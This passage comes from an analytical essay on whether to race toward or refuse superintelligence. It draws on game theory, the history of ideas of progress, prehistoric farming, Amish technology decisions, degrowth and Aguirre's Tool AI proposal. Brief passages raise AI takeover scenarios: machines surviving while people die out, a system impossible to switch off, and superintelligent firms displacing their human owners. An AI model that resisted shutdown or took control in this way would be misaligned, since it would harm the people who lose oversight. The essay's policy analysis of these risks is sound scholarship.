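More teams usually mean more danger, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. When μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

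More surprisingly, information can raise the risk, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead it is will take only as much care as its lead allows. When enmity (e) is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level (s) of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know their lead can't adjust like this. Reducing enmity also helps. With two fully informed teams, halving e cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

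Rivals don't necessarily have to keep everything secret, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve. In their model, the harm comes from knowing how close the others are to winning. Knowing that a rival has stopped would do a lot of good in the assurance game. An inspector would probably learn both how close a rival is and whether it has stopped.

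Every team in this model has to compete, so the model can't show whether anyone would refuse. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. But it does support the idea that a close race adds to the danger, and when that is true, holding back can be better than joining the race.

### Believing that a race is coming

In the assurance game, each power's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. Call that probability q. At p = 0.2, racing leaves a power 10 worse off than holding if the rival holds, and 7.2 better off if the rival races. It should therefore race when 7.2q is greater than 10(1 − q), which means when q is above about 58 per cent. If each power thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to race, both race. Each sees the other do what it feared, though both would have preferred to hold and get 0.

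The greater the danger, the surer a power must be that its rival will race before it decides to race too. At p = 0.12, a 21 per cent chance that the rival will race is enough. At p = 0.5, the power would have to be about 90 per cent sure. Shared alarm can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and then make the outcome in which neither power races more stable.

Persuading both governments that superintelligence is inevitable may therefore cause them to race. But at p = 0.05 each government races regardless of what it expects the other to do, so changing their expectations wouldn't prevent the race. Belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling only if the governments already think the danger is fairly high.

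James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that this belief also serves the people who spread it. He calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". If superintelligence seems near, investors have a reason to put money into the companies building it, researchers have a reason to join them, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Other kinds of AI research then go short of money and people, which makes the prediction look more credible. Each company can also point to a less careful competitor as its reason for hurrying. O'Sullivan thinks talk of an arms race with China works the same way, by making restraint look unpatriotic.

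A belief can be profitable and still be true. O'Sullivan's account of how money and talent follow a prediction is convincing, but his suggestion that the warnings are mainly a strategy for power is harder to establish. His account holds without that suggestion, because a sincere executive who expects rivals to race will behave the same way as a cynical one.

Some of the evidence for a coming race is also weaker than it looks. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to the 2025 call for a prohibition by citing Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. Wu had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement is good evidence of what Alibaba intends while American companies are racing, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if those companies stopped.

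Dafoe answers the complaint that talk of inevitability robs people of their agency by arguing that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible. Otherwise they will waste effort where competition will cancel it out. This is sensible, but in an assurance game what is possible depends partly on what people believe is possible, so an expert who tells governments that restraint is hopeless also makes restraint less likely.

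### More players, and players who disagree

Adding players makes trust harder. If a power has one potential rival with a 10 per cent chance of racing, it can safely hold back at p = 0.2. If it has ten, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one races is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. That is above the 58 per cent threshold, so if the payoffs stay roughly the same, the power should race even though it trusts each rival individually. Borretti counts only the United States and China as contenders, which is about the best case for restraint, and cheaper chips would make restraint harder. Governments are also divided internally, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may prefer a quick gain to what is best for the country.

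Restraint is even harder when the two powers disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The less worried power will race whatever the other does. The more worried power knows this, so it races too, even though it expects to lose 17.2. Both will hold back only if each is worried and knows that the other is too.

Each power can say it is worried, but the optimist also has a reason to say so, because it would gain 5 by racing secretly while the other held. A power that believes in a 20 per cent risk has no wish to cheat on a partner it trusts, but it can't prove this by saying it is worried. That is why the agreements proposed since 2025 depend heavily on verification. Tan warns that checks on research could slow most of a race and still leave it unstable near the end, when a short sprint might be enough to win.

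Growiec thinks refusal would remain unstable for as long as people know how to build the technology. In the strict sense of game theory, this is wrong at p = 0.2, because if both powers are holding back, neither gains by racing alone. But if safety research lowered the risk that both powers perceive from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, racing alone would bring an expected gain of 2. The game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and both powers would race. Each would then have an expected result of −6.28, compared with 0 when the technology was more dangerous and both held back. Partial progress on safety could therefore end a refusal before superintelligence was safe enough to be worth building.

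The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that people will always be this bad at acting together. Replying to the Mechanize founders' claim that the course of technology is already settled, he concedes that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but argues that they ignore that this could change. He thinks the long-run trend is towards more deliberate collective choice. A civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its own path of technological development. In the two-power game, that would mean better ways to agree on p, reduce each side's suspicion of the other and make a promise to share the prize believable.

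This is a fair reply to anyone who treats today's rivalry as inevitable, but it has no date attached, and neither do the claims of inevitability it opposes. Kulveit himself describes a race between people building tools that help humanity coordinate and people building AI that would leave humans with less power; the second group has far more money.

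## Who decides which direction is forward

Competition can push every society in the same direction without making any of them better off. Dafoe's example was farming, which he thinks left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. People still tend to call farming progress, so they must be judging it by some measure on which it was an advance. Anyone who says that refusing superintelligence would mean refusing progress must also be relying on some measure of progress.

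The belief that history as a whole improves is barely 300 years old, as the science writer Philip Ball points out in The New World's *The death of ‘progress’*. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote a classic statement of it in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the revolutionary government. He divided history into ten stages, the last still to come, and thought human improvement had no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes the Enlightenment view that history tends towards freedom. In one version of that view, history has a goal of its own, so progress is inevitable and people can do little to advance or obstruct it. Claims that superintelligence is inevitable have much the same form.

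In The Idea of Progress (1920), the historian J. B. Bury traced the idea, which he defined as the belief that civilisation "has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". He also saw that nobody can check this belief without knowing where civilisation ought to be going.

### Five measures

People building AI seem to measure progress most often by technical capability. On this measure, a society has progressed if it can do things it previously couldn't. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, makes the best case for caring about capability. He thinks modern prosperity comes from the growth of useful knowledge. But this measure leaves out what people do with their capabilities, so the invention of nerve gas counts as an advance.

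The anthropologist Leslie White proposed in the 1940s that cultures advance as they harness more energy per person. The historian Ian Morris uses a similar measure in his index of social development. He estimates that people in the West each captured about 4,000 kilocalories a day at the end of the last ice age and about 230,000 in 2000. Morris doesn't claim that capturing more energy is better, but the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) do. By this measure, a country that burns less fuel because it has insulated its houses has gone backwards.

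Many economists prefer to measure progress by income. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, interviewed for Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, puts the correlation between income and life satisfaction at around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations that high usually come from comparing country averages, and the link among individuals is much weaker. Frey adds that without growth, people can only get richer by making others poorer, which is bad for politics. But income leaves out leisure, unpaid work, harms that nobody pays for and how the money is distributed. Frey himself wishes that nobody had developed the cotton gin, which cleaned cotton so cheaply that it made slavery in the American South far more profitable.

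The psychologist Steven Pinker measures human welfare directly, by how long people live, how safe they are and whether they can read. These measures are closer to what most people care about, but they leave out other species and the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. Death statistics are the same whether the world has avoided nuclear war by good management or by luck.

Immanuel Kant hoped for moral and political improvement when he argued in 1795 that governments should renounce war and abolish standing armies. That kind of progress is separate from material comfort, and people disagree about which changes count as gains. Ball notes that many people around the world see abortion rights or gay rights as signs of decadence. He also points out that China has grown much richer without fairer political representation, so one kind of progress needn't bring another.

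### What farming did

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, and people in several other regions developed it independently. It clearly increased technical capability, and it also increased the total energy people captured, because a field yields more food than the same area of wild land. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to estimate population in and around Italy, and found that it rose sharply when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. They also cite genetic research suggesting that population growth increased fivefold after people took up farming in Europe, southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

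The first farmers had no money incomes, but the closest equivalent is how much food they got for an hour's work. The economist Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated this from records of recent foragers and of farmers who used only hand tools. His method counts work that is easy to overlook. Suppose an hour in the field produces a kilogram of grain, and pests and next year's seed take a quarter of it. Each usable kilogram then costs 1.33 hours. If husking and grinding take another hour, and three-quarters of the grain is edible at 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the farmer gets 2,625 kilocalories for 2.33 hours of work, or about 1,125 an hour. (These are illustrative figures, but they are realistic.)

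Bowles found that cultivation returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662. Farmers also depended on one or two crops and had to wait months for their food. Allowing for those disadvantages lowered the ratio of farming's return to foraging's from 0.63 to slightly under 0.6. The data cover only a handful of foraging societies, and the difference is clear on one of his statistical tests but borderline on another. However, most of the likely errors would overstate farming's returns, because the farmers in his records had metal tools and crops that people had been improving for thousands of years.

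Farming produced more energy per hectare than foraging but less per hour of work, so anyone who measures progress by energy has to choose which to count. Bowles thinks farming spread for reasons other than productivity. Settled parents could raise more children, and farmers had stores worth stealing, which gave them a reason to arm themselves. Their greater numbers then let them push foragers off the land.

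Present-day evidence on leisure comes from the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom mostly forage while others also work in rice fields. For *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues made 10,706 observations of what people in ten camps were doing at intervals through the day. Camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work had less leisure. The results imply that people in the camp with the most such work spent about 15 percentage points less of their daylight time at leisure than people in a camp with none. The difference was about 22 points for women, and the team found no clear effect for men. Seed Daily reports the team's estimate that Agta who mainly farm work about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who forage.

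This shows that farming can reduce people's leisure, but Dyble and colleagues warn against applying this finding directly to prehistory. The Agta trade about half of their fish and meat for rice and other goods, which gets them two or three times as many calories as eating the catch would. Early foragers couldn't make this trade. The pattern also differs in other societies. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* found that men's work rises from around 45 to 55 hours a week as they move fully into paid labour, while women work nearly 55 hours throughout.

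### Shorter farmers, and how much shorter

Height is a common measure of welfare in prehistory because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Older studies estimated that the first farmers of western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Later research has found smaller differences.

The migrants who brought farming to much of Europe may have had genes for being shorter, which complicates comparisons of height before and after farming. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* by studying 167 skeletons that had also yielded DNA, only 23 of them from before farming. Men averaged 168.6 cm before farming and 164.5 cm among early farmers, and women averaged 157.3 cm and 151.0 cm. After allowing for each person's genes for height, the farmers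 were still 3.8 cm shorter than expected relative to the foragers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. But a fuller correction for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, which chance would produce 12 per cent of the time.

A larger study weakens the case further. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) measured the thigh bones of 659 people. They found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that the difference was at least partly genetic.

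The timing is also a problem. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that people in some regions had been getting shorter long before they farmed. Heights stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops themselves over thousands of years, and rose in northern Europe, perhaps because people there drank milk. Still, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found the broader pattern of falling stature in 14 analyses from several continents, while noting exceptions.

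The evidence on disease is stronger, but it points to a later date. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the remains of 1,313 people for the DNA of microbes. They found no diseases that people catch from animals before about 6,500 years ago. Detections peaked around 5,000 years ago, when keeping livestock was widespread. This suggests that keeping herds did more harm than growing the first crops. The method can miss diseases, though, and is unlikely to detect tuberculosis at all.

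A population can grow even while its members become less healthy. According to *Demography of grandmothering*, settled Agta mothers, who farm more, have an average of 7.7 children, while mobile mothers have 6.6. More children die in the settled camps, but settled mothers will still raise more children to adulthood if a child's chance of surviving there is at least 86 per cent (6.6/7.7) of that in a mobile camp.

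Even people who agree to measure welfare may disagree about whether farming was progress. Imagine that a valley supports 100 foragers, each with a welfare of 10, and later 500 farmers, each with a welfare of 8. Average welfare has fallen by a fifth while total welfare has quadrupled, and skeletal evidence cannot settle which of these matters.

On the political measure, early farming looks like a step back, since more hierarchical societies followed it, while foragers such as the Agta are fairly egalitarian. But the large societies that later abolished slavery and gave everyone the vote also depended on farming. Two people using the same measure could reach opposite conclusions if one judged farming after one thousand years and the other after twelve thousand.

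### Has innovation been good for people?

Over the past two centuries, the measures have moved together more often. In Enlightenment Now (2018), Pinker shows world life expectancy rising from about 30 years in the mid-eighteenth century to about 71, and the share of people in extreme poverty falling from around 90 per cent in 1820 to 10 per cent. In his earlier book on violence, he found that murder rates in Europe had fallen at least tenfold since the late Middle Ages. According to Sikora and colleagues, until around 1850 at least a quarter of all children died before age one and around another quarter died before 15.

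Mokyr explains why these gains continued when earlier bursts of invention had faded. He divides useful knowledge into knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of techniques. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen often didn't know why their techniques worked, which made the techniques hard to improve. Once scientists and craftsmen began learning from each other, better understanding led to better techniques, and better instruments led to more understanding. This explains well why capability grew, but explaining human welfare also requires knowing which techniques people chose to develop and who benefited.

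The Consilience Project, a publisher of essays on threats to civilisation, argues in Development in Progress that the usual story of technological progress leaves out the damage it causes. In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley stopped car engines knocking by adding lead to petrol. Lead is poisonous, especially to children, and American cars released more than 200 million pounds of it in 1979. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. The essay cites an estimate that lead poisoning caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. It concludes that a change is progress only if the people making it identify its side effects and deal with them as far as reasonably possible.

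Leaded petrol is a strong example, since engines ran better and sales rose while the harm went uncounted. The essay is less convincing when it tries to explain away Pinker's figures. It objects that much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer infants dying, but that doesn't make the improvement less real. Benefits can also go uncounted, as when vaccinating a child protects neighbours who paid nothing, so a rule that accounts only for hidden harms will lead us to reject too much.

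In Power and Progress (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a machine that increases output raises wages only if it makes additional workers more valuable to employers and if workers have the power to demand a share. In medieval England, landlords and the church took most of the gains from better mills and farming methods. In the early decades of industrial Britain, output grew while wages barely rose and working hours lengthened. Wages improved later, as new industries needed more workers and those workers organised and won the vote.

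Acemoglu and Johnson don't deny that people are better off now than in 1750, so most of Pinker's data is compatible with their argument. They reject the idea that the benefits of new technology spread automatically. Superintelligence would severely test that idea. If a machine could do virtually all intellectual work better than people, a firm that depends on such work would gain little from an additional worker, and a strike by its staff would pose little threat. Abundance might still reach everyone, but through political decisions rather than wages.

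### Progress from and progress to

The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes a kind of progress that doesn't require knowing the final goal. A notice for his lecture at Temple University distinguishes teleological progress, or getting closer to a goal, from pragmatic progress, or solving some of one's present problems. His chapter *Scientific Progress and the Search for Truth* calls these "progress to" and "progress from". He argues that science makes the pragmatic kind. Doctors who learned to prevent smallpox made progress even though nobody could describe perfect health.

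Kitcher's view answers Bury's difficulty and removes one argument for superintelligence, which is that history has the greatest possible intelligence as its goal and a society that stops short has failed to reach it. On Kitcher's view history has no such goal, so superintelligence is worth building only if it would solve problems that people actually have without creating worse ones. This isn't an argument against superintelligence either, since cancer, ageing and poverty are all present problems.

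The idea of pragmatic progress also has to account for side effects. Midgley solved a real problem. The first farmers may have too, since growing a little grain made sense if it replaced the wild foods that took the most work to gather. But a series of solutions can still leave people in a situation they wouldn't have chosen, and by then there may be too many people to go back.

### Refusing one technology

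Supporters of superintelligence have a strong case if progress is measured by welfare. In 2024 Amodei argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if superintelligence brought a cure ten years sooner, refusing to build it could mean 100 million more deaths. Growiec and other opponents reply that a society can refuse one technology and still make progress, because researchers could keep looking for cures with the help of much less capable AI systems.

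The table compares four possible futures with the present. It assumes that superintelligence would be as powerful as its supporters expect.

| Measure | Safe, with the gains shared | Safe, with a few people in control | Machines survive and people don't | Never built, other research continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Far higher | Far higher | Far higher | Higher |
| Energy captured | Far higher | Far higher | Far higher | Probably higher |
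| Income | Far higher | Far higher on average | Nobody left to earn it | Higher |
| Human welfare | Far higher | Depends on the few | None | Higher |
| Moral and political improvement | Perhaps higher | Lower | None | Depends on how governments enforce the ban |

Measured only by capability and energy, the best of these futures looks no different from one in which everyone is dead. Anyone who thinks the difference matters needs another measure, and so can't defend superintelligence just by saying it would be more advanced. The last column supports Growiec, because a world without superintelligence could still improve on every measure. It would probably improve more slowly, though, and people would die because of the delay. His reply is also weaker if a lasting ban has to extend to chips and other research, because more of the progress he wants to keep would be lost.

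Disagreement about what progress means doesn't by itself justify refusing to build superintelligence. It equally undermines the claims that refusal is a step backward and that it is a step forward. If disagreement were enough, it would also have justified refusing smallpox vaccination, which many people opposed.

Disagreement can justify waiting if people can learn something in the meantime. Suppose a society thinks superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to it and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Building now has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2. If a delay would reveal which is true, the society could build only in the good case, for an expected value of 6 minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 4. If the delay would reveal nothing, the society would take the loss and gain nothing from it.

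Waiting can help settle some of the dispute, such as whether anyone can control a superintelligence, or whether less capable systems could find the same cures. Frey says that it's often hard to know whether a technology is good until people have adopted it, and that institutions learn by trial and error. That works when a society can survive its mistakes, but when a mistake could cause human extinction, people have to learn what they can before they build. Neither experiments nor a longer delay will show how much political equality is worth giving up for longer lives. A society has to decide that by a procedure its members accept.

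The people who build and fund AI currently make most of the decisions about which direction is forward. Ball thinks leading figures in Silicon Valley, including Altman, have to some degree come to see technological progress as a moral duty, and regulation and even democracy as obstacles to it. He adds that their wealth buys them political influence. They may be right about the benefits, but their view of what counts as forward has no more authority than anyone else's.

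A society that measured progress differently would still face the competition Dafoe describes. The Consilience Project criticizes progress but concedes that groups pursuing a low-technology future are unlikely ever to become a majority. Farmers displaced foragers from their land, even though many of the foragers may have had more leisure.

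## Choosing technology for ends other than the greatest capability

Critics of the drive for ever more powerful technology sometimes say that society should be less goal-oriented. This can sensibly mean stopping once there is enough, or valuing some activities for more than their results. Taken literally, it is bad advice, since institutions such as hospitals need goals to be useful.

### Two ways to be less goal-oriented

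Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people seldom look for the best possible option. They set a standard and accept the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing. Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she accepts the first offer of 80 or more, she will sell after five offers on average, for an average price of 90. If she holds out for 100, she may never sell.

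Economists often reply that this is still maximising, once one counts the cost of looking. If each new offer costs the seller 2 in time and advertising, it makes sense to stop at 80, because one more offer has a one in five chance of beating 80, by 10 on average, and so is worth only 2. But if looking becomes free, a maximiser holds out for more, while a seller who only ever needed 80 still stops there.

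The difference between maximising and settling for enough matters most when a society risks losing everything. A society that maximises expected wealth would accept a 90 per cent chance of ten times its present wealth and a 10 per cent chance of ruin, because the expected result is 0.9 × 10, or 9 times what it has now, while a society that thinks it already has enough would refuse. But Simon also observed that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find. If a society's idea of enough grows with its wealth, it will behave like a maximiser, but more slowly.

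The philosopher Kieran Setiya draws the other distinction in his book Midlife (2017). Telic activities, from the Greek for "end", aim at their own completion. Walking home is an example. Atelic activities, such as going for a stroll, have no point of completion, and people can get what is good about them while doing them. Eradicating a disease is telic, while friendship, worship and bringing up children are largely atelic.

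This distinction helps show which activities are worth handing over to machines. If a machine finds a vaccine sooner, patients gain and lose nothing, but a machine can't go for a walk on someone's behalf. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a meeting of Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, who reason similarly that studying scripture requires toil, so automating it would defeat the purpose. They planned a communal fast and discussed keeping AI out of schools and homes, though other Haredi groups mocked the idea of a ban.

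Neither distinction guarantees restraint. A researcher who loves designing AI for its own sake may carry on even if nobody needs the result, and a society content with its wealth may still want to defeat its neighbour.

Chapter 80 of the Daodejing, a Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, describes a small country whose inhabitants own tools that do the work of ten or a hundred people but leave them unused. Nobody rides in the boats and carriages or displays the weapons. The people enjoy their food, clothes and homes, and grow old without visiting the next country, though they can hear its dogs and roosters. They live this way out of restraint, since they already have the technology. However, the chapter reads as advice to a ruler on how to keep people this way, even by returning them from writing to keeping records with knotted cords, so the people may not have had a say.

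### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group who live mostly in the rural United States, decide collectively which technologies to use. They don't reject technology in general. The historian Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machinery, but wants nothing to do with mobile phones. The Amish judge a device mainly by what it will do to families and congregations. Cars would scatter people who now live close together. *The Technium* explains that homes wired to a generator in town became tied to the town's rhythms and concerns. Batteries are more acceptable because, according to Elizabethtown College, they are more local and controllable.

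A church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, usually makes the decision. Newport, relaying Kevin Kelly's account in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, writes that an enthusiast typically asks the bishops for permission to try a new device, and everyone else watches what happens. Some people don't ask, and Nolt says they may push the limits for months or years before the congregation tells them to stop.

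Meanwhile, members discuss the device informally and look at what neighbouring districts are doing. Twice a year, before communion, they review the Ordnung, their mostly unwritten code of conduct. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't impose a decision, but he manages the agenda and can delay one. The burden of proof is on whoever wants a change. Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003) explains that any consensus becomes part of the Ordnung, which members promise to obey for life. Those who break that promise risk excommunication and shunning.

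Many rulings restrict a technology without banning it. Members may ride in a hired car but not own one, because owning one would make them more independent of other people. Rules are strictest in schools, looser at home and loosest on distant building sites.

Amish and Mennonite churches have debated the telephone for more than a century. By the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones on lines they shared with neighbouring farms. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of two women gossiping about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and its leaders decided it would be better to have no phones. Many families disconnected theirs in 1910, but others refused, and the church split and lost a fifth of its members. The group that left blames a dispute over shunning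 more than the telephone. The local Old Order Mennonites, a similar group, had let ordinary members keep their phones in 1907, after a deacon pleaded with their bishop to avoid a split.

The Amish still found phones useful at times, so families put up shared ones in booths at the ends of farm lanes. In the 1990s builders began carrying mobile phones. Opposition grew when phones gained internet access, which was already taboo. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Ems describes a substitute from a settlement that sends out about 100 building crews a day. The "black-box phone" is an ordinary desk telephone with a cellular adapter that plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is deliberately inconvenient. It is awkward to carry, it can't send texts, and the whole crew shares it and can hear every call.

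Nolt visited districts in three states where people had given up their mobile phones for cordless phones with a wireless base. Kelly's rule is that societies almost never give up a technology except for something better. These districts fit that rule only if the users decide what counts as better.

### Growth and dependence

A growing number of people live the Amish way of life. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, up 32 per cent since 2017, and says it doubles about every 20 years. Growth over the past year was slower, at about 2.5 per cent, which would double the population in 28 years. At least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults.

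Few outsiders join the Amish, so nearly all the growth comes from families with an average of five or more children. At five children per couple, a community could keep its numbers roughly steady even if only two in five stayed, so the growth is mainly evidence of large families. The 85 per cent who stay are better evidence that people raised as Amish find the life worth living, though Ems notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education, which must make leaving harder. She also mentions strictly enforced gender roles and how devastating shunning can be.

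Some Amish congregations now have members who use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a man in Holmes County, Ohio, who called ChatGPT from a flip phone to ask about an excavating machine because his church bans smartphones. One historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that under 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI, which would be fewer than 2,000 people out of about 40,000. Competition is part of the reason some have adopted it. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes the owner of a metalworking firm with about 30 staff, who says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

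Amish communities depend on people who live differently. Outsiders buy their furniture, build the cellular networks they use and drive them in vans. Sick Amish people go to ordinary hospitals, and Elizabethtown College lists specialist clinics that treat the inherited diseases found among them. The Amish refuse to fight in wars, but the United States defends them anyway and excuses them from military service and some other duties of citizenship. Japan lost its freedom to ignore Western technology when Perry's steamships arrived, whereas the Amish can still refuse technology partly because they live inside a powerful state that tolerates them. A whole country that made the same choices would need another country to protect it.

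The Amish method would also be hard to apply to superintelligence. A congregation can watch one household use a telephone and disconnect it later, but nobody can safely test a machine this way if the first one might be impossible to switch off. The Amish decide only what they will use, and have never tried to stop other people from inventing things.

### Would degrowth change what people build?

Changing what the wider economy rewards would go further. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that an economy organised around growth would produce dangerous superintelligence even if engineers had learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, treats competition among firms as a kind of natural selection. Firms grow largely by reinvesting the earnings they keep, which for the economy as a whole are

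RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is what firms produce, wL is the wages they pay for labour L, K is their capital, i is the rate they pay to the households that own or lend it, δ is the rate at which it wears out, and g is net taxes. People live on wages, returns on capital and whatever governments pay for with taxes, and all three are costs to a growing firm.

Suppose two firms each start with 100 in capital and earn 20 per cent a year. One pays half its earnings to its owners and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent. After 50 years, the second is more than 75 times as large as the first. Pueyo imagines this process continuing with superintelligent managers and hardly any political limits. In his scenario, wages fall to subsistence or to nothing, firms without human owners displace the rest, and the economy keeps growing although it no longer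 serves anyone. He hopes managers and shareholders can be persuaded to help prevent this, since they would lose out too.

Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, a planned move to a smaller economy in which people share more and value sufficiency. Firms would publish audited scores for their social and environmental conduct, and buyers and governments would favour those with good scores, so paying decent wages would help a firm grow. Pueyo warns that this has to happen before a point of no return, which might come well before superintelligence.

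Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is an unlikely supporter of Pueyo's argument about wages. Drago quotes him as putting the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Pueyo's argument about owners is weaker. Nonprofits have never had to pay dividends, but they haven't displaced ordinary companies, because investors put money into firms that promise a return. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and moved towards a conventional company structure because it needed more capital than donors would give. Pueyo could answer that a superintelligent firm might earn so much that it no longer needed investors. But governments would have to let this happen, and rich countries currently tax heavily and spend much of the money on welfare.

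Degrowth also seems unlikely to prevent superintelligence. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb within four years of a ruinous war, with no private firms competing to grow. A government that wanted superintelligence could likewise fund it from a shrinking economy. Degrowth would remove a commercial motive for building it, but not the military one, and a country that shrank alone would be weaker against its rivals. Pueyo calls for international reform, but this would face the same problems of trust as any other agreement. Someone concerned only about superintelligence would give up much less by restricting it directly.

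### Tools or replacements

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a narrower restriction. He rates AI systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants to stop developers from building any system that is very high on all three. They could still build systems that combine two of these traits. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers hard questions on any subject could be general and intelligent but not autonomous. He calls such systems Tool AI, provided people keep meaningful control of them. Limits on computing power would reinforce the rule, and developers of systems high on all three would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault.

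He thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" this way. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. He accepts that the categories are hard to keep separate, since making a system far more capable in one respect tends to raise the others, and a very general and clever system may be easy to make autonomous. Keeping them separate has become harder since he wrote. By late 2026, general-purpose models often completed software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more.

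Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think tools that assist workers will lose to full automation in any case. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, whereas a company with humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. The same limit applies to office work. If a person must do a tenth of a job, no tool can raise that person's output more than tenfold, but a company with autonomous systems can keep increasing output by running more of them.

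Drago answers that people will pay for tools that keep them employed. Threatened workers far outnumber the companies trying to replace them, so makers of assistive tools would have more customers and get feedback sooner. Costs should fall as production grows, as they did with solar panels. He also thinks a few talented researchers could change the direction of the field by working on such tools. He urges them to start soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend, and admits he can't guarantee success.

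Building AI to assist people rather than replace them would probably work for as long as a person with a tool does better than the machine alone. In chess that period was short: for some years after computers began beating world champions, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but the human now adds little. What developers learn from building assistants also helps them build replacements, and vice versa, because the same models can power both.

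Drago's company is developing AIs that learn from one person and act only for that person. Such an AI might eventually do its owner's job unaided, and the owner would then live off the AI's earnings. The plan may therefore protect people's incomes better than their jobs.

The room-cleaning argument is weaker against Aguirre's proposal, which doesn't depend on tools succeeding in the market. A company can't benefit from a cheaper robot it isn't allowed to run. The Amish builders who share a telephone already accept a less efficient tool because of a rule, and they stay in business. But their rule applies only to them, while Aguirre's would have to apply to every country able to build the forbidden systems, so rivalry becomes a problem again.

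### The price of waiting

Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Aguirre concedes that cures would come later with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that a society can wait until superintelligence is safe and almost everyone will still get the benefits. That is true of future generations, but people who die in the meantime would miss the cures.

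Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper Astronomical Waste concludes that safety matters far more than speed, though supporters of faster progress sometimes cite only its estimate of the loss from delay. If people could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, Bostrom calculated, each second of delay loses the chance of about 100 trillion human lives, even on a conservative estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long and equally valuable throughout, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

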